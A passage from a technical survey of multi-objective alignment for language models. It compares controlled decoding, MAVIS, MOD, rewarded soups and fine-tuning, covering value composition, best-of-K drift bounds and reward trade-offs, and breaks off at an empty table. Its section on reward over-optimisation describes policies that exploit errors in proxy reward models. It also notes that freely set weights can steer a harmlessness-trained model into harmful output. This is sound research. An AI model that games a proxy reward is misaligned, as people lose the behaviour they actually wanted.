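Controlled decoding's base-model values add exactly, but the optimal values that allow for later steering, $V_{\eta,k}=\eta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r_k/\eta}]$, do not. For expectations over the base model's completions and non-negative weights that sum to one, Hölder's inequality says that

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_k e^{w_kr_k/\eta}\Bigr]\;\le\;\prod_k\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r_k/\eta}\bigr]^{w_k}$$

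Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\eta$ turns the left side into the optimal value of the combined reward and the right side into the weighted sum of the separate optimal values. The weighted sum is therefore never lower than the optimal value of the combined reward, and the two are equal only when all the objectives would steer the rest of the response in the same way.

Suppose that, at $\eta=0.1$, a decoder must choose among four tokens. Each token has the following probability under the base model and leads to the following rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

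- "Split" leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal chance.
- "Steady" always leads to (0.6, 0.6).
- "Rare" leads to (1, 1) one time in ten, and otherwise to (0, 0).
- "Mixed" leads to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.8, 0.8), with equal chance.

The table rates each token with equal weights on the two objectives. The last column is the value that an optimal decoder would use.

| Token | Sum of base-model values | Sum of optimal values | Best single-objective policy | Correct value |
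|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rare | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Mixed | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Adding the optimal values puts "Split" first, although it is the worst choice. After "Split", a decoder optimised only for helpfulness could reach (1, 0), and one optimised only for harmlessness could reach (0, 1), but no decoder can reach both. If "Split" and "Steady" were the only options and equally likely under the base model, a decoder using the summed optimal values would choose "Split" with probability 0.96 instead of the correct 0.27. Adding the base-model values correctly ranks "Split" below "Steady", but puts "Rare" last when it should come first.

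MAVIS adds values of this kind, so it has this problem, which is the "illusion of control" that MO-MPO avoids.

Haarnoja and colleagues bound the error for two equally weighted objectives. Their policies earn a bonus for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform base policy. The bound depends on how much the two separately optimised policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ disagree, as measured by the Rényi divergence of order one half:

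$$D_{1/2}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)=-2\log\sum_z\sqrt{\pi_1(z)\,\pi_2(z)}$$

For text, the sum of optimal values is too high by at most the largest total of $\tfrac{\eta}{2}D_{1/2}$ along any continuation. (The paper's main text omits the proof's factor of one half, which makes the bound looser but still valid.) If the token after "Split" decides the outcome, $\tfrac{\eta}{2}D_{1/2}$ is 0.43, which equals the difference between 0.93 and 0.50.

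The divergence between two deterministic policies that choose different actions is infinite, and it shrinks as the policies become more random. Adding optimal values is therefore more accurate at higher temperatures. At $\eta=1$, the sum for "Split" is 0.62, which is 0.12 too high.

A second bound limits how much worse the combined policy can be than the optimal one. Haarnoja and colleagues concede that it is probably loose. It adds up the first bound over every later step, so it grows quickly with length. Suppose that 100 tokens remain, half the divergence is 0.05 nats at each one, and $\eta=0.1$. The first bound then limits the error in the values to 0.5, but the second limits the policy's shortfall only to about 25, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

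Adding Q-functions worked well in the robot experiments because the tasks were compatible, but helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict much more than these tasks did. A simulated arm learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position in one task and a given vertical position in another. The combined policy pushed it about as close to the target as policies trained on both goals together. A real robot arm learned to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy succeeded in three of ten attempts, the avoidance policy in none and the combined policy in all ten.

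The error can also be corrected exactly. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, derive a recursive formula for it. For text, with weights $b$ and $1-b$, the amount to subtract after a prefix $u$ is

$$\Delta_b(u)=-\eta\log\sum_z \pi_1(z\mid u)^{b}\,\pi_2(z\mid u)^{1-b}\,e^{-\Delta_b(u,z)/\eta}$$

with $\Delta_b=0$ for a finished response. Each step takes account of the disagreement over the next token and of the corrections still to come. The correction depends on the weights, so a network that estimates it has to take them as an input, and Hunt and colleagues note that estimation becomes much harder with more than two tasks. Much of the convenience of training one scorer per objective is then lost.

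They also extend an older alternative, generalised policy improvement, which evaluates each single-objective policy on the combined reward and uses the highest value for each action. These values can be added exactly because each sum concerns one policy. The values are never too high, and the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy it draws on. The ratings in the table's fourth column put "Rare" first and "Split" last, but underrate "Mixed" because neither single-objective policy would usually choose the (0.8, 0.8) ending. For language models, this approach would also need a value for every reward under every policy, which means nine values for three objectives.

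### Reward scale and cost

The table compares MO-MPO with tokenwise controlled decoding and MAVIS.

| | MO-MPO | Controlled decoding | MAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution it tilts | Current policy | Base model | Base model |
| What it combines | Tilted distributions | Base-model values | Values under single-objective steering |
| Effect of multiplying one reward by 20 | None, if the budgets stay the same | That reward dominates | That reward dominates |
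| Cost of new weights | A new training run | None | None, though the temperature may need adjusting |
| Cost of a new objective | A new training run | One new scorer | One new scorer, usually trained over several rounds |
| Extra work for each token | None | Every scorer rates the candidates | Every scorer rates the candidates |

MO-MPO's fixed budgets make it insensitive to the scale of the rewards, but they also let a reward that is pure noise move the policy as far as an informative reward with the same budget. In controlled decoding, a reward that barely varies has little influence, so users first have to put the rewards on a common scale, either once or, as Swiss-Knife does, within each batch of candidates. In a summarisation experiment, Carleton and colleagues doubled one reward to bring its variance closer to the other's.

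In decoding, the best temperature can change with the weights. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Carleton and colleagues reduced $1/\eta$ from 3.0 to 1.5 as the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.2 to 0.8. With their 13-billion-parameter model, however, they used one temperature for all the mixed weights within each pair of objectives. Training can also avoid a new run for each setting of the weights if the policy takes them as an input, as DiME's can.

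Adding a new objective takes less work in controlled decoding because the developer can reuse the base model's responses, score them with the new reward and train one more scorer. MAVIS can reuse them only in its first round, since later rounds need text steered towards the new objective.

In the MAVIS experiments with two summarisation objectives and a 13-billion-parameter model, collecting data and training the value models took about 19.3 GPU hours, while fine-tuning one model per objective with PPO took just under 17. This was one of the less compute-intensive cases for MAVIS, with one round of training for one objective and two for the other, whereas helpfulness in dialogue took four.

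A fine-tuned model takes no more computation to run than the base model, while MAVIS uses every value model to score 40 candidate tokens at each step. Each value model has about 1.1 billion parameters. Two of them raise the computation per token to nearly eight times that of the 13-billion-parameter model alone, according to Han and colleagues' formula for tokenwise decoding. Carleton and colleagues also tried distilling three value models into one with three outputs, which makes the computation for scoring almost independent of the number of objectives. The distilled version still earned a higher weighted reward than rewarded soups at five of the six settings they tested.

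Which approach takes less GPU time overall depends on the number of preference weightings and the amount of text generated. At about 8.5 GPU hours per PPO run, training a separate model for each of eleven weightings would take about 93 GPU hours, 74 more than MAVIS. If generation time grew in proportion to computation, MAVIS's extra computation during generation would cancel that saving after it produced as much text as the base model alone could write in about 11 GPU hours. The break-even point is probably later, because a GPU can score many candidates in parallel. Decoding can also serve users with different weightings in the same batch, whereas separately trained models each need their own batch.

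## Does controlled decoding gain more reward than fine-tuning for the same drift?

A policy that drifts far from the base model may lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure, so less drift is better for the same reward. Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding with fine-tuning at equal drift, using one reward at a time. On their small model, blockwise decoding generally gained more reward than fine-tuning, but best-of-$K$, which needs no scorer for unfinished text, did at least as well as blockwise decoding.

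### Drawing the curve

A reward–drift curve shows how much reward a method gains at each level of drift. The experimenter varies the setting that controls drift and plots one point for each value, averaged over many prompts.

| Method | Setting varied | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenwise controlled decoding | Strength of the scorer, $1/\eta$ | Measured |
| PPO, DPO and IPO | Strength of the KL penalty | Measured |
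| Best-of-$K$ | $K$ | Upper bound |
| Blockwise controlled decoding | $K$ | Upper bound |

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, is a variant of DPO with extra regularisation. Mudgal and colleagues used online versions of DPO and IPO, in which the model being trained writes two responses and the one with the higher reward counts as preferred. All three fine-tuning methods need a new training run for every point on the curve.

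To measure drift, one samples responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the new policy and averages their log ratios:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)\bigr]$$

Measuring drift requires the probability of each response under both policies. A fine-tuned model or a tokenwise decoder computes this probability while generating. With best-of-$K$, a response's probability depends on how its reward ranks among all the responses the base model could have written. There are too many of these to list, so the usual solution is an upper bound on the drift.

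### Bounding the drift of best-of-K

Suppose we arrange all possible responses in order of reward and give each one a slice of the interval from 0 to 1, as wide as its probability under the base model. Sampling a response is then the same as drawing a uniform random number $u$ and seeing which slice it lands in. Best-of-$K$ draws $K$ numbers and keeps the largest, which has density $Ku^{K-1}$. The divergence between these two distributions of $u$ is

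$$\int_0^1 Ku^{K-1}\log\bigl(Ku^{K-1}\bigr)\,du=\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The response shows only which slice $u$ fell in. Discarding information can't increase a KL divergence, so the drift is at most this large.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the drift, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. If a model has two equally likely responses, the drift cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $K$ increases. The bound is close when the $K$ samples are almost certain to differ, as they are for long, open-ended replies. It is loose for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where many samples will be the same.

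Beirami and colleagues also propose a tighter estimate, which uses the selected response's probability under the base model. At $K=50$, the bound is 2.93 nats. The estimate is also 2.93 if the response's probability is 0.01, but it is 2.27 if the probability is 0.1 and 0.69 if it is 0.5. They conjecture that the estimate is never too low on average, but have only numerical evidence for this.

In blockwise decoding the bound applies once per block, so for a response of $L$ tokens in blocks of $M$ it becomes

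$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left\lceil\frac{L}{M}\right\rceil\right]\left(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\right)$$

where the brackets around $L/M$ mean rounding up. At $K=6$ each block adds at most 0.96 nats, so three blocks add at most 2.88, about as much as one best-of-50. The table shows four ways to write a 96-token response with a bound of between 2 and 3 nats.

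| Block length | Blocks | $K$ | Bound (nats) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (best-of-$K$) | 1 | 50 | 2.93 | 4,800 |
| 32 | 3 | 6 | 2.88 | 576 |
| 16 | 6 | 3 | 2.59 | 288 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.32 | 192 |

The bound also grows with response length. If blockwise decoding lengthens its responses from 96 to 192 tokens, its bound doubles even though $K$ stays the same. This puts blockwise decoding at a disadvantage in an experiment that rewards length.

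Comparing upper bounds on drift for some methods with measured drift for others favours the methods whose drift was measured. Beirami and colleagues point out that the true curve for best-of-$K$ is at least as good as the published one, and the same is true of blockwise decoding. Mudgal and colleagues also note that they measure drift over whole responses, which PPO, DPO and IPO are designed to limit, while controlled decoding limits drift one token at a time.

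### Results for length, dialogue and summaries

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base model and the starting point for the scorers and reward models. They considered only drifts below 10 nats, because policies that drifted further showed clear signs of overfitting. For dialogue and summaries, they used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to measure how often each method's response was better than the base model's. The table compares blockwise CD-Q with the other methods.

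| Task | Compared with fine-tuning | Compared with best-of-$K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies to Reddit conversations | Better than PPO, DPO and IPO | About equal |
| Helpful and harmless replies to Reddit conversations | Much better than PPO and IPO | Worse |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Better than IPO | Worse |

In the first row, $K=6$ gave about the same length and drift as best-of-50. Tokenwise decoding also beat the three fine-tuning methods on length, with either kind of scorer. On helpfulness and harmlessness, however, tokenwise decoding was little better than fine-tuning. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did well there but poorly on length.

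The length result is the clearest because the reward is exact and needs no judge. The win rates on dialogue are harder to interpret because PaLM 2-L was told to choose the response that was more "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", with no mention of harm. The results therefore show that people might find the responses more helpful, but provide little evidence about whether they were safer. The instructions for judging summaries listed the same qualities and did not mention brevity or covering the main points of the post.

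Although 8-token blocks look very efficient in the table of bounds, they rely on 12 predictions, most made long before the response is finished. This may be why shorter blocks generally did worse on helpfulness and harmlessness at the same drift.

The combination of DPO and blockwise CD-Q had the best curve overall, narrowly ahead of CD-Q alone at larger drifts. Mudgal and colleagues estimated its drift by adding DPO's drift to the bound for CD-Q, for instance 2.5 nats from each. However, the exact drift of the combined policy $\pi$ is

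$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The last term is an average over the responses that CD-Q selects, whereas DPO's drift is an average over all of the DPO model's responses. CD-Q selects responses with high predicted rewards, and DPO has already made such responses more likely, so the last term is probably larger than DPO's drift. In an extreme case, where both steps are exact tilts for the same normally distributed reward, two steps of 2.5 nats add up to 10 nats, not 5. The narrow lead at equal drift is therefore uncertain. The saving in computation doesn't depend on this estimate. The combination reached a win rate of 0.7 with $K$ as low as 4, while CD-Q alone needed 32.

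### Why best-of-K is hard to beat

No policy can earn a higher expected reward than the exponential tilt at the same drift, because the tilt is the exact solution to the constrained problem. Best-of-$K$ has a better curve than PPO because it comes very close to the tilt, while PPO falls short of it in practice. This is surprising because only PPO is designed to target the tilt.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, made the first part of this precise. Let $\pi^*$ be the tilt at temperature $\eta$. For any other policy $\pi$,

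$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]}{\eta}$$

If $\pi$ drifts no further than the tilt and earns almost as much reward, the right-hand side is small, so the two distributions must be nearly the same. Yang and colleagues show that best-of-$K$ meets these conditions for very long responses if the tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens. When $K=e^{m\delta}$ for a response of $m$ tokens, the divergence per token between best-of-$K$ and the tilt with a drift of $m\delta$ approaches zero as $m$ grows.

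Real text violates the independence assumption. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) weakens it by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that sums terms for neighbouring stretches of text, and reaches the same conclusion. But both theorems let the number of samples $K$ grow exponentially with response length. At 0.03 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens would need about $10^{13}$ samples. The divergence is also an average per token, so the total may still grow with response length.

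Results for a single choice are more relevant to practice. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that best-of-$K$ equals the tilt if and only if the gap between the maximum reward and a response's reward is exponentially distributed. In terms of the random number $u$, the reward is then $b+c\log u$ for constants $b$ and $c>0$. The tilt multiplies the base density by an amount proportional to $u^{c/\eta}$, and best-of-$K$ multiplies it by $Ku^{K-1}$. The two agree when $\eta=c/(K-1)$, so best-of-$K$ is optimal for such a reward at every $K$.

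For other rewards the loss is small. If the reward is normally distributed under the base model, the tilt gains $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations, and best-of-$K$ gains the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal samples. The table compares these gains. In the blockwise rows, the reward is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance, one for each block.

| Method | Drift bound (nats) | Gain (standard deviations) | Largest possible gain |
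|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 | 0.96 | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| Best-of-50 | 2.93 | 2.25 | 2.42 |
| Three blocks, $K=6$, perfect scorer | 2.88 | 2.19 | 2.40 |
| Three blocks, $K=6$, scorer correlation 0.5 | 2.88 | 1.10 | 2.40 |

With a perfect scorer, choosing among six blocks three times is almost as good as choosing among 50 whole responses, as in the length experiment. In the last row, the scorer's predictions correlate at only 0.5 with the true value of each block, which halves the gain but leaves the drift bound unchanged. This is a likely reason blockwise decoding fell behind best-of-$K$ on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the scorers were much less accurate than the reward model.

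Best-of-$K$ is even closer to optimal when the aim is to win comparisons with the base model. Comparing its response with one from the base model involves $K+1$ independent samples, and the base model's is the best of them only one time in $K+1$. So best-of-$K$ wins up to $K/(K+1)$ of the time, as Beirami and colleagues prove. At $K=6$ that is 85.7%, and the highest win rate any policy could have at the same drift of 0.96 nats is 85.9%.

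These limits help us judge how well the results would carry over to newer models and training methods. Mudgal and colleagues tested small models from 2023, and PPO's results depend heavily on tuning. A better training algorithm could close the gap between PPO and best-of-$K$. But if the reward is roughly normal, even perfect training would gain only 6% to 10% more than best-of-$K$ for values of $K$ between 2 and 1,000. Controlled decoding has more room for improvement, especially the tokenwise version, which drifted two to three times as far as Q♯ on newer Llama models.

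### When more reward makes responses worse

So far, the reward has been treated as the true objective. But a learned reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that maximises it too strongly will exploit its errors, a problem called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid collecting large numbers of human judgements, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

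The gold score first rose with drift and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\log d)$$

The constants depend on the reward model. The formula for best-of-$K$, chosen using data up to $K=1{,}000$, also predicted the results for $K=60{,}000$, at about 10 nats. By these formulas, best-of-$K$ loses its entire gain at four times the drift where its gold score peaks, and PPO does so at about 7.4 times the drift at its own peak.

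PPO drifted much further than best-of-$K$ to reach the same gold score, which agrees with the results on PaLM 2. Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty to limit drift, but adding one did not raise the gold score at a given drift. PPO reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-$K$, so fine-tuning may produce better responses if more drift is acceptable, even though it gains less reward per nat of drift.

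The fall in the gold score means that the proxy makes worse errors on the unusual responses that strong optimisation finds. If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of every gain on the proxy would be real, and the gold score would keep rising. Larger reward models and more training data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes.

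Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The PPO formula fits their win rates well. Its error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence and about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

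One remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested this for both reinforcement learning and selection among finished responses. Optimising for one reward model did not always raise the score from another trained on the same data. Combining models reduced the problem, particularly when they had been pretrained separately, but did not remove errors that all the models shared.

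Controlled decoding can exploit errors in the same way, because its scorer learns from a reward model and adds errors of its own. The dialogue and summary experiments used PaLM 2-L as a separate judge, which gave some protection against favouring methods that exploit the reward model but would not reveal errors that the judge and the reward model share.

### What drift leaves out

Drift doesn't measure how much text a method generates, and both best-of-$K$ and blockwise decoding generate about $K$ times as many tokens as a fine-tuned model. Mudgal and colleagues therefore compared DPO with blockwise CD-Q using the same amount of sampling. The DPO model wrote $K$ whole responses and kept the best, while CD-Q chose among $K$ blocks at a time from the base model. With length as the reward, CD-Q had the better trade-off between reward and drift at $K=4$, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with $K$.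 For helpfulness and harmlessness, they applied both selection methods to the DPO model at $K=4$ and the results were about equal, so the advantage with equal sampling is clear only for length.

A method that drifts less from the base model may need more computation. Beirami and colleagues analyse a method that keeps sampling responses until one has a reward above a chosen threshold. If the responses are long and varied, this method can win 85.7% of comparisons with the base model using 3.5 samples on average, at a drift of 1.25 nats. Best-of-6 reaches the same win rate with a drift of only 0.96 nats, but always needs six samples.

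Methods with equal drift can also carry different risks. Gao and colleagues argue that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise, since some changes to a policy add drift without affecting the reward, and small, well-aimed changes can greatly alter its behaviour. Best-of-50 can make any one response at most 50 times as likely as before, and three blocks at $K=6$ can make it at most $6^3=216$ times as likely, whereas PPO has no such limit. A harmful response with a probability of one in a million would therefore remain rare under either decoding method, even if the reward model mistakenly gave it the highest score, but PPO could learn to produce it regularly.

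Developers can avoid generating extra responses by training a model to imitate best-of-$K$. Beirami and colleagues cite several methods for this, and note that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned their model on responses chosen by best-of-$K$. If the imitation is accurate, the fine-tuned model has the same reward and drift as best-of-$K$ but generates only one response per prompt.

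## Which approach gives the better trade-off between objectives?

Decoding methods have mostly achieved better Pareto fronts than rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of models tuned for one reward each. They have roughly matched MORLHF, which trains a separate model for every set of weights. The evidence for both findings is limited, and most of it comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested their own method, MOD, and Carleton and colleagues, who tested theirs, MAVIS. The largest model on which either group compared decoding with multi-objective fine-tuning was Llama 2 13B.

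### Following the requested weights

A Pareto front shows which trade-offs a method can reach, but not whether a user who requests one of them will get it. For example, three imaginary methods could choose between a frank answer, a careful answer and a refusal, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) respectively. The first method gives the frank answer when most of the weight is on helpfulness, the careful answer when the weights are equal, and the refusal when most of the weight is on harmlessness. The second swaps the frank answer and the refusal. The third always gives the careful answer.

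The table gives each method's hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), and its weighted reward averaged over three requested weights on helpfulness (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1).

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 11 | 3.47 |
| Swaps the extremes | 11 | 1.87 |
| Ignores the weights | 9 | 3.00 |

The first two methods have identical fronts and therefore the same hypervolume, but the second is the worst of the three to use. Hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which policy.

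Hypervolume does not measure steerability, which researchers assess in several ways. He and colleagues checked whether each reward rises as its requested weight increases. Karouzos and Aletras reported how far each reward moves across all the settings. A model could do well on both measures and still give a user a worse policy than another setting would. The average weighted reward would show this, but it depends on the units of the rewards and does not account for drift.

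### Helpfulness against length in controlled decoding

The controlled decoding paper has one experiment with two separately weighted rewards. Mudgal and colleagues used CD-FUDGE to train one scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness together and another for length, then used both to choose between blocks of text. Using the first scorer alone raised the win rate against the base model but also made the responses longer. Adding a negative weight on length returned the length to about its original level, but the win rate fell.

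The result shows that weights set at run time can change the balance between two objectives. It doesn't show whether the resulting trade-off is good, because the experiment has no fine-tuned baseline. A baseline was possible, although retraining takes a lot of compute. Mudgal and colleagues write that the experiment would be "impossible" with PPO, DPO or IPO because these methods need retraining for each combination of rewards. But they had already trained several models with each method to cover a range of drifts in their single-reward tests, and a few more runs on weighted sums of the rewards would have provided the missing comparison.

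### MOD against rewarded soups and MORLHF

Shi and colleagues did compare MOD's fronts with those of fine-tuned baselines. These were rewarded soups and methods that train a model for each weighting, such as MODPO, a version of DPO for a weighted sum of rewards.

| Task | Base model | Against rewarded soups | Against training for each weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Llama 2 7B | Generally ahead | Generally ahead of MORLHF |
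| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, in pairs | Llama 2 7B | Ahead on every pair | Behind MORLHF on harmlessness and humour |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness on safety prompts | Alpaca 7B | Generally ahead | Slightly behind MODPO |

In theory, MOD and MORLHF should produce the same policy, so any gap between them comes from imperfect training or from MOD combining models one token at a time. MOD's lead on summaries therefore suggests that PPO did not reach the best policy. MOD has a clearer advantage in training time. Each PPO run took 18 hours, so training for eleven weightings of two rewards would take 198 hours, compared with 36 hours for the two models that MOD combines.

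The most detailed results are for all three dialogue objectives at once. The table gives the weighted reward at each setting, with the weights in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, humour. The last column gives the highest reward, under the same weights, among the three models that Shi and colleagues tuned for a single reward each.

| Weights | MOD | Rewarded soups | Best single-reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
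| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 (humour) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmlessness) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| One third each | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
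| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpfulness) |

The paper highlights a 12.8% improvement over rewarded soups, which comes from scores of 0.44 for MOD and 0.39 for rewarded soups at equal weights. Percentages mean little for learned rewards. MOD did better than rewarded soups at seven of the ten settings and worse at the other three.

These scores depend on both the quality of the front and the effect of the weights. At every setting, rewarded soups gave more helpful responses, while MOD gave more harmless and funnier ones, so the same weights lead to different places on the two fronts. We can compare the fronts themselves at settings where the two methods have similar rewards on two of the objectives. MOD at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and rewarded soups at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) differ by at most 0.08 on helpfulness and harmlessness, but MOD scores 0.87 for humour and rewarded soups 0.56, so MOD's front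 is clearly better there. Where helpfulness has most of the weight, the fronts nearly coincide. Rewarded soups at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has rewards of 1.34, −0.55 and 0.05, and interpolating between MOD's last two settings gives 1.34, −0.59 and 0.13. Most of rewarded soups' lead in those rows therefore comes from where the weights place it on its front.

A model tuned for a single reward beat both methods on weighted reward at all ten settings. For a user who cares equally about the three objectives, the model tuned only for humour would score 0.66 and MOD would score 0.44. This is probably because opposed rewards partly cancel, as in the three-reply example, so the combined policy stays closer to the base model and can lose when only reward is compared. MOD's drift from the base model is unknown, so there is no way to check whether less drift made up for the lower reward.

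The comparison also lacks a random-switching baseline. Suppose a system randomly sends 28% of prompts to the helpfulness model, 42% to the harmlessness model and 30% to the humour model. Its average rewards would be 0.15, 0.49 and 0.63, compared with 0.15, 0.50 and 0.67 for MOD at equal weights. MOD may still be preferable because it aims for a compromise in each response, but average rewards can't show this advantage.

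### Why averaging parameters can fall short

Shi and colleagues use a two-layer network with three possible replies to prove that rewarded soups can miss the best policy. Each tuned model raises the score of its own reply by 1. Because the network multiplies the parameters of its two layers, averaging two models equally gives each of their replies a score of ½ × ½ = ¼. MORLHF and MOD would also favour the two replies equally, but with a score of ½ each.

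They also made rewarded soups fail in a real network, using two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. In one model, they flipped the signs of two attention matrices in each of the last two layers, which leaves the model's output unchanged because the two sign changes cancel. The front for rewarded soups then fell well behind MOD's, although the two fronts had been comparable before. Copies fine-tuned from the same starting model are unlikely to differ in this way, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary use.

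In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues examined what happens when the tuned models are imperfect. They trained versions of Mistral 7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, stopped the training early, and combined the models with equal weights. A reward model then scored the responses on these three attributes plus correctness and coherence. They repeated the experiment, replacing the KL divergence in training with other measures of drift. The table gives the average score across the five attributes.

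| Measure of drift in training | MOD | Rewarded soups | Best single-reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 59.52 | 57.78 | 58.95 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 59.41 | 57.59 | 58.48 |
| 0.3-divergence | 56.02 | 54.43 | 57.19 |
| 0.5-divergence | 56.39 | 51.71 | 56.85 |

MOD beat rewarded soups every time, but it only twice beat the best of the models it combined. With the 0.3-divergence, its lead over rewarded soups came entirely from complexity and verbosity. Rewarded soups scored slightly higher on correctness and coherence, and the two tied on helpfulness. Whether longer, more complex answers are better depends on the user.

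### Weights outside the usual range, and larger models

MOD also works at weights where rewarded soups fail. On the safety prompts, Shi and colleagues lowered the weight on harmlessness from 0 to −4 and raised the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 5. MOD's harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.26 to −14.88, and its responses remained readable. Rewarded soups repeated a single word once the weight on harmlessness reached −2. This is evidence of MOD's good steerability, but it also means that anyone who can set the weights freely can get harmful text from a model trained to be harmless, so a developer would have to restrict the weights.

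In their largest test, Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned on dialogue preferences for safety and the other on general feedback. The scores come from standard benchmarks, so no method is judged by the reward it was trained on. The weights are listed in the order coding, safety, general.

| Model | Reasoning | School mathematics | Toxic output (%) | Coding |
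|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 7B | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.68 |
| Safety, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD, nearly equal weights | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| MOD, weights 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

The mixture beat the coding model on every measure when coding had 75% of the weight. When the weights were nearly equal, it reasoned better than any of its components but coded worse than all three, so averaging predictions can evidently damage a skill that only one component has. The mixture also uses 33 billion parameters for every token. The experiment includes no model fine-tuned for all three goals, so it doesn't show whether decoding is better than training at this size.

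### MAVIS against fine-tuned models

Carleton and colleagues used the same kinds of objective as Shi and colleagues: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour for dialogue, and quality and faithfulness for summaries. They compared MAVIS with rewarded soups, MOD and multi-objective online DPO (MOODPO), which trains one model to follow weights given in its prompt. They also compared it with MORLHF, but only on Llama 2 7B because MORLHF takes a lot of compute to train. They trained MORLHF with PPO at six weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

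MAVIS's front lay beyond those of MOD and rewarded soups on both model sizes and both datasets. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it also matched or passed MORLHF's. MOODPO reached or passed MAVIS's front in some places, but its responses changed much less when the requested weights changed.

The paper's most precise figures are for single-objective policies, which lie at the ends of each front. The table compares MAVIS with PPO.

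| Objective | MAVIS reward | PPO reward | MAVIS drift (nats) | PPO drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
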